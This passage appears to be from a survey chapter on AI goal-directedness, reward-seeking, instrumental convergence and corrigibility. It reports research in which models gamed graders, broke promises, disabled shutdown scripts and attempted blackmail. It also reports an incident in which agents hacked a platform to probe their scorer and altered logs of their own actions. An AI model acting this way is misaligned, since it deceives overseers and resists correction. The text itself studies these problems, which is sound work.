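In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the two-way comparison with a score for any chosen goal. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. Because a system may pursue a goal imperfectly, they consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that performs that well, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level.

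When there is only one decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid s, a]\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures competence. At $\beta = 0$ the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal one. With $|A|$ actions available at each step, the maximum-entropy goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

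In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictive policy does the same, with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because negative values of $\beta$ are allowed and its behaviour depends just as clearly on where the cheese is.

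Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system can't influence. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff and enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell because more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the official one.

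This search for a utility function could easily run into Shah's problem, since any behaviour fits some function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by having the evaluator choose which variables the goal may concern. If those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. If the evaluator leaves out the variables that the system's goal concerns, the score will be misleadingly low, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal. They also warn that the score describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so a different goal that coincided with the real one there would score just as well.

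### Ability and effort

A weak chess player may try as hard to win as a grandmaster, but wins less often and would get a lower score on either of these measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a system uses the ability it has:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

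$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the system's average result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. If acting at random gives a 15 cm tower, a model that could build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one scores 2/3.

To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the researchers told it that repeated measurements would improve its estimate. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower the model could have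 built if it had measured as carefully in the full task.

The experiments, run in March and April 2025, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Ranked by how fully they used their abilities, the models came in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly kept that order in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This ranking differed from their ranking by performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained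 well below what it could do.

The method assumes that a model can combine the parts of a task. If it can't, a failure of planning would look like a lack of effort. The method also covers only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and a model trained to keep answers short may stop taking measurements because brevity competes with that goal. The models tested are now old, and the researchers couldn't test reasoning models systematically because these often invented the environment's replies.

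Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internals of one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model saw a whole maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its choices evidently depended on the task rather than on how the maze was drawn.

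Arghal and colleagues tested the model in mazes with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the exit in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model collected that key in 67% of runs. A goal of reaching the exit doesn't predict this attraction to keys. The researchers could also read a rough map from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for itself and the exit, and its moves mostly agreed with that map. A move that looks irrational on the real maze may therefore make sense on the model's own map, which would not be visible from behaviour alone.

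### Whose description is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger, and each goal would lead to the same run. An evaluator has to pick one before computing a score, and the score then measures how well the evaluator's model fits the mouse. They also describe a mouse beside a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Even random movement is then an optimal way to reach the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how the evaluator sets up the model. Adding a second mouse makes measurement harder, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

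Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this, since they present their own definition as relative to an observer. The ambiguity matters less when two descriptions predict different behavior. One could test the mouse by offering it cheese without protein, or protein without cheese. In the warehouse, putting a photograph in front of the camera would distinguish a robot that wants parcels on the shelf from one that wants the reward signal. Some ambiguity will always remain, because nobody can run every such test. But the most important question for safety is often narrow, such as whether a system will follow its developer's intention or its reward when the two conflict, and an experiment can answer that.

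### Two accounts of what reward does

As described earlier, Alex Turner and Michael Cohen disagree about whether a trained system comes to aim at reward. Turner could be right that it need not, because the policy-gradient update doesn't require the robot to represent reward at all. If the robot has never held a photograph in front of the camera, no reward has strengthened that behavior. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

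Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, but expect training to produce models that do aim at it. Developers train a language model on many tasks, each scored by an automated grader. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost all of them, unlike a habit such as running to the right, which helps in one game. A model that does this also gets full marks whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training cannot penalise it.

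Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it for another reason, such as to avoid being modified. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

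### Proxy rewards in small worlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give controlled evidence for the failure that requires no concept of reward. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017, into text for language models. Several have an observed reward, which the agent is supposed to collect, and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In Boat Race, the designer wants laps of a track, but the observed reward comes from stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduces the agent's observed reward only if a supervisor is watching, but it always counts as a violation in the hidden score.

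GPT-5-mini averaged an observed score of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4 in Absent Supervisor. In Boat Race it ended up stepping back and forth onto one arrow tile, but Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4, close to the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps between observed and hidden scores as specification gaming, but they did not describe the objective or the reward to the models, so a model that took a shortcut may just have been guessing what the task was. All four models used the shortcut in Absent Supervisor whether or not a supervisor was present, which a model trying to collect the observed reward would not do. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so its failure came partly from not knowing the task.

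Behaviour that looks safe could also come from a misunderstanding. One environment contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and the hidden score rewards agents that neither avoid nor disable it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, about the maximum, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

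The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward, using the group-comparison method GRPO described earlier. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap. Training produced one:

| Environment and model | Observed score after training | Hidden score after training |
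|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | About 22 | About 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |

In Boat Race, the models learned almost at once to move back and forth. This earned more reward than wandering about, so each update strengthened it, and they never tried a full lap that could have earned more. More precise credit for individual steps didn't help, and neither did a prompt to explore, a longer record of past moves, or a bonus for randomness. The corridor robot got stuck in the same way by always taking the better-looking route. A model can get stuck this way without any concept of a grader.

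The largest model's result in Absent Supervisor may be different. Its observed score was close to the maximum, which leaves little room for punishments, so it probably learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was absent. Even so, it could have learned to associate one symbol on the grid with a penalty without understanding what a supervisor is. Researchers have to change a model's beliefs about a grader to find out whether it acts on them.

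### Two copies with opposite beliefs

One could tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes one such test, in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But models often recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a trap and wrote the code that the user preferred, which reveals little about what it would do if it didn't suspect a test.

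Højmark and colleagues, in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained the beliefs into the model's weights. They trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos, written as if certain facts were true. The documents described what each party rewards or prefers but never how AI models behave, so the model had no example to copy.

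Their first attempts changed only one belief and failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. A model that learns what the grader rewards could likewise assume that users want the same thing. The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers coding style $f$ and that users prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

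$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that favoured users over the grader would have a negative gap.

They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of a run that trained for ability and included no safety training. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely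 that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected every pair. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two.

In the next experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing the task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its work only by using that tool. The documents for one copy stated that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while those for the other copy stated the reverse.

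| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little. The copy that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its word 91% of the time, although it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty would not reassure a developer much, because it depended on what the model thought would earn a good grade. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

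To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party. In simple Python tasks, each model showed a gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. In the three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training and the original model's existing bias. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one style in the simple Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less strongly. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the training seems to have taught a broader interest in pleasing the grader.

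These results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward never becomes something a model aims at. They fit a more moderate version of Turner's position, in which reward need not become a goal, since the grader influenced the early checkpoint much less than the late one. The evidence that this influence grew comes from a single training run, on short tasks, and from versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training. Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens of invented text may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. A small gap would be difficult to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, and a model may have learned an implanted fact without using it during a task. More capable models might detect that a belief had been implanted. The experiment shows that the late checkpoint served what it took to be the grader's wishes,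 but not that it would tamper with its reward.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

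The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of unnoticed mistakes in the test. They could not succeed honestly, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. According to METR, the attack seems to have been aimed more at finding out how the automatic scorer worked than at stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

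The agents' behaviour resembles the theoretical argument about the robot and the photograph in several ways. The agents had a hypothesis about where their score came from, namely that the scorer would check whether they had reached the answer by the intended route as well as whether it was right. They shared evidence about this and ran experiments, some of which risked an agent's own score to gain information for the others. Agents that believed they had already spoiled their own chances sometimes ran these experiments, and they had little to lose if a test failed. Michael Cohen's argument requires an experiment of this kind, in which the agent risks little.

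METR understands that OpenAI had not built the check that worried the agents. The agents had found the right answers early on and could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a nonexistent check by deception, and looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. Some succeeded on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The agents' beliefs about the scorer, including a false one, therefore explain their behavior better than the scorer's actual rules do. This is what one would expect of reward-seekers, as Højmark and colleagues define the term.

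The incident is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody could rerun it with agents that held different beliefs. An agent that was determined to finish its assignment, and believed that finishing meant getting a passing score, might have done the same. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most of the 1,200 had no honest way to succeed, so their number doesn't show how common such behaviour is when a task can be done.

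## Sub-goals that many goals share

A delivery robot, a floor-washing robot and a security robot have different goals, but all three need a charged battery, and none can do its job once it is switched off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues more generally that some means would help an agent towards a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His examples include survival, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. If he is right, an agent with a harmless-looking goal might still resist correction or compete with people for resources they need.

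### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose the warehouse robot stands at a fork. The left branch ends at its off switch, where the robot will stay forever. The right branch leads to a hall, from which it can go to the loading bay, the workshop or the yard and stay there forever. A robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future goes to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is down the right branch three times in four.

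The argument also works without probabilities. If an assignment of rewards makes the off switch the best end state, swapping the rewards of the off switch and the loading bay means the robot should go right instead. Every assignment that favours the left branch therefore has a counterpart that favours the right. Four different rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, of which 6 favour the left branch and 18 the right.

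Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments where the count can't be done by hand. If the long-run outcomes reachable through one branch include a copy of those reachable through the other, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring the larger set. The theorem guarantees only half, although the share in the example is three quarters.

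They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to collect reward from there, over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

As before, $V^*_R$ is not scaled by $1-\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 0.5 at the off switch and 0.75 in the hall, where it can pick the best of three options.

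In the game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions on those states therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

Seeking power can still be suboptimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. Power is an average over reward functions, so large gains under a few of them can raise it even if reaching the extra options is a detour under all the others.

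### From the theorem to trained systems

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent fully observes, and its main form concerns agents that weigh the distant future as heavily as the present. If the robot at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward at the off switch with the reward in the hall, and the odds would be even. The count also weights every permutation of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove nothing about other agents.

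Turner later wrote that the paper makes a strong version of a mistake he had since argued against, treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise. He also conceded to an early critic that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. Training stops far short of the optimum, and the goals an agent learns may be distributed quite differently from the reward functions a programmer could write.

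A sequel from 2022, by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its reward or some other setting redirects it to a different outcome. A robot that picks the worst end state, or picks at random with a preference for good ones, still takes the right-hand branch in three quarters of cases, because its rule treats the four end states alike. A robot that always turns left is not retargetable, so the count does not apply to it. Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how easily training could have pointed the same model at other outcomes, a question that experiments could address.

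### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what the agent would probably do. He finds that in a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, each action is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the actions are. The result at the fork is different because the robot there still has a second choice to make after turning right.

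One of the three biases Gallow finds in larger or longer decisions is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with a guaranteed outcome can give the agent exactly what it wants or what it doesn't want, while a gamble's value averages over several outcomes, so the gamble is less often the best option. The effect can be small. In one example with three options, the agent picks them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

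The agent also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will choose between $a$ and $b$, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose $a$. If it keeps its present desires, it can pick whichever of two outcomes it presently prefers. If it changes them, it gets one particular outcome. If the values it presently assigns to these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. The third bias, towards actions that allow more choices later, is the one in Turner's tree.

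None of this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette allows more choices later, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person who is asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

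Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting states at all. Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the right branch still has three, the best end state lies in Dreamland 10 times in 13. By the logic of the theorem, designers could then make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead value all ten states alike because they all amount to being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do. It is hard to see how anyone who relies on the count alone could escape this dilemma, because the number of states depends on how the modeller divides up the world.

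Thorstad also points out that disempowering humanity goes far beyond avoiding shutdown. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would want power so much that nothing else they value would hold them back. He doubts that training will produce such agents, and reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine curing cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a model's description of what it would do may differ from what it does. The late o3 checkpoint described earlier broke its promises in most runs when it believed that finishing the task earned reward.

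The goals people actually write are far from random, and they give a better reason to expect convergence. Turner has pointed out that rewards usually add up over time. A robot that gets a reward of 1 for each parcel collects more the longer it runs, and so does one that gets 1 for each clean square metre of floor. Both have a reason to stay switched on that doesn't depend on how anyone counts end states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the thesis would be less informative about present systems than about future ones that nobody can yet test.

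### How much a designer would have to specify

A different argument for expecting catastrophe is based on how much information a safe goal would need. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a designer whose true preferences are a reward function $r^*$ over outcomes. The designer can't write $r^*$ down and gives the agent a substitute $\hat r$ instead. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises $\hat r$. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores only what happens, not how the agent brings it about.

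Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first is a policy chosen in ignorance, such as that of a robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and is useless but does little harm. The second is the policy of a superintelligent robot that maximises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants, and rearranges the world to do so. They assume that the second is much worse than the first, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two.

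Avoiding catastrophe then requires that $\hat r$ carry a minimum amount of information about $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward, $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares two biased coins whose chances of heads are $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is at most one in a million, the designer must convey at least 2.3 million bits. The factor $1/p$ arises because any single good outcome may be out of reach, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

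But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than a phone photo. The bound becomes prohibitive only if outcomes are far harder to attain, or unrelated goals are far worse, than in this example. Marklund and colleagues think both are true. They describe a coding agent that runs an electricity grid, where each outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

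The first theorem assumes that the designer's rewards for different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. This describes human preferences poorly, since almost every future with working electricity is better than almost every future without it. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, and $p$ then becomes the chance of reaching a group. If a capable agent could reach some good group half the time, the bound in the example falls to about 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping won't help much, but their argument covers only a special case in which all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. The result makes the difficulty of specifying a safe objective precise, but the weakest step in applying it is the claim that preferences generalise so little.

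The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. They would not cover an agent that kept asking questions or kept learning what people want by watching them. They also might not cover a model trained by reinforcement learning and then deployed with its weights frozen, because it no longer explicitly optimises anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe.

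### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Bostrom's list includes keeping one's present goals, but an agent that can edit its own program could change them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether it would choose to depends on how the designers wrote its value function. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

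Suppose it has ten games left and wins 60% of them. After the change it would have no reason to play well and would win 5%. Three kinds of agent value the change differently:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves from | Value of changing | Value of not changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or later policy | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
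| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 0.5 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and afterwards may care only about surviving to enjoy it. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't realise the change would affect how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent does not change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to is also optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code.

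An agent therefore preserves its goal only if it foresees what a modification would do and judges the result by its current goal. The proof assumes that the agent already knows the consequences of each modification, and it doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard program that reports who has won.

The realistic agent also poses a danger. Like the agent that avoided its user to keep its reward program, it will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learns about people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. If they made it explore at random, it may remove the exploration because exploring lowers its expected utility.

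### The off switch

Switching an agent off is the simplest correction, and Stuart Russell gave the standard reason why an agent might object even without an instinct for self-preservation: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would still want to leave its off switch working.

In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to its owner is $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the owner. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait, in which case the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the owner but is unsure what that is. If $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the owner lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

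$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot plans to rearrange the shelves. It assigns an 80% probability to the plan being worth 10 to the owner and a 20% probability to it being worth −20, because it would ruin a system the robot doesn't know about. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the owner always decides correctly, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner stops the plan whenever it would do harm, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

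| Robot's belief about the plan | Owner decides correctly | Acting at once | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of −20 | Always | 4 | 8 |
| The same | Two times in three | 4 | 4 |
| The same | Half the time | 4 | 2 |
| Certain that it is worth 10 | Always | 10 | 10 |
| Certain that it is worth 10 | 95% of the time | 10 | 9.5 |

The owner's decision is valuable to the robot because it provides information, as the trip through the short corridor did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the owner is perfectly rational, the robot never loses by waiting for the decision, and gains if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. The gain disappears if the robot is certain. If it is certain and the owner sometimes errs, it does better by disabling the off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let the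 child switch it off.

The more confident the robot is in its plan, the more reliable the owner's decisions must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the robot gives the plan a 99% chance of being worth 10, the owner must decide correctly more than 98% of the time. A robot may therefore lose its reason to defer as it learns its owner's preferences. That would be harmless if it had learned them correctly, but a robot that is confidently wrong has just as little reason to wait, and the off switch matters most when the robot is wrong. Even a robot that knows exactly what its owner wants could be missing a fact about the world that the owner knows.

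Making the robot more uncertain is only a partial answer, because a robot that is too uncertain asks about everything and is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command to the game and sets a stricter standard. The robot should neither block its shutdown nor cause it, and should work effectively the rest of the time. One condition for this is that its preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other.

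### Shutdown experiments with language models

Several experiments in 2025 tested whether language models would resist shutdown or replacement. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would run a shutdown script when the model asked for the next problem. Some models edited or disabled the script so that they could finish. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did this at least sometimes, and in some conditions a model did it in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models obeyed that instruction less often when it came in the system prompt, even though developers use the system prompt for their most authoritative instructions.

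Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed what this meant in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated clearly in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's researchers answered that some models still interfered with shutdown when Palisade tested them with clear instructions, and that a developer shouldn't have to find the right wording to keep an off switch working.

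The two sides disagree less than it seems. A model that disables a script to finish its problems is doing what the coffee argument predicts. That argument doesn't depend on a wish to survive, so finding no such wish doesn't count against instrumental convergence. But the effect of a clearer prompt shows that finishing the task was not a fixed goal that outranked everything else for those models. They seem to have weighed two instructions and given priority to the wrong one.

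Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models in a scenario where they managed a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and critics thought it practically suggested blackmail. In a separate version, Claude blackmailed in about 55% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as playing along with an obvious story. All these models date from 2025, and the rates are weak evidence about the models companies deploy now.

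### Weakening the maximiser

Several proposals try to remove the pressure towards extreme plans at its source. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) replaces the best plan with a reasonably good one. The agent starts from a base distribution of plans that is thought to be safe, such as what a human worker might do. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their base probabilities. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any measure of harm $c \ge 0$,

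$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If one human plan in a million is disastrous and the agent picks at random from the top 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if nobody knows which plans are disastrous. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each decision separately. If it picks from the top 10% ($q = 0.1$) ten times in a row, a particular sequence of decisions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was for the human. If useful plans are rarer than disastrous ones, no choice of $q$ can make useful plans likely and still guarantee a low risk of disaster.

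Developers of language models use a softer version of the same idea. During reinforcement learning they subtract a penalty for departing from a base policy, usually the model as it was after learning to predict human text:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

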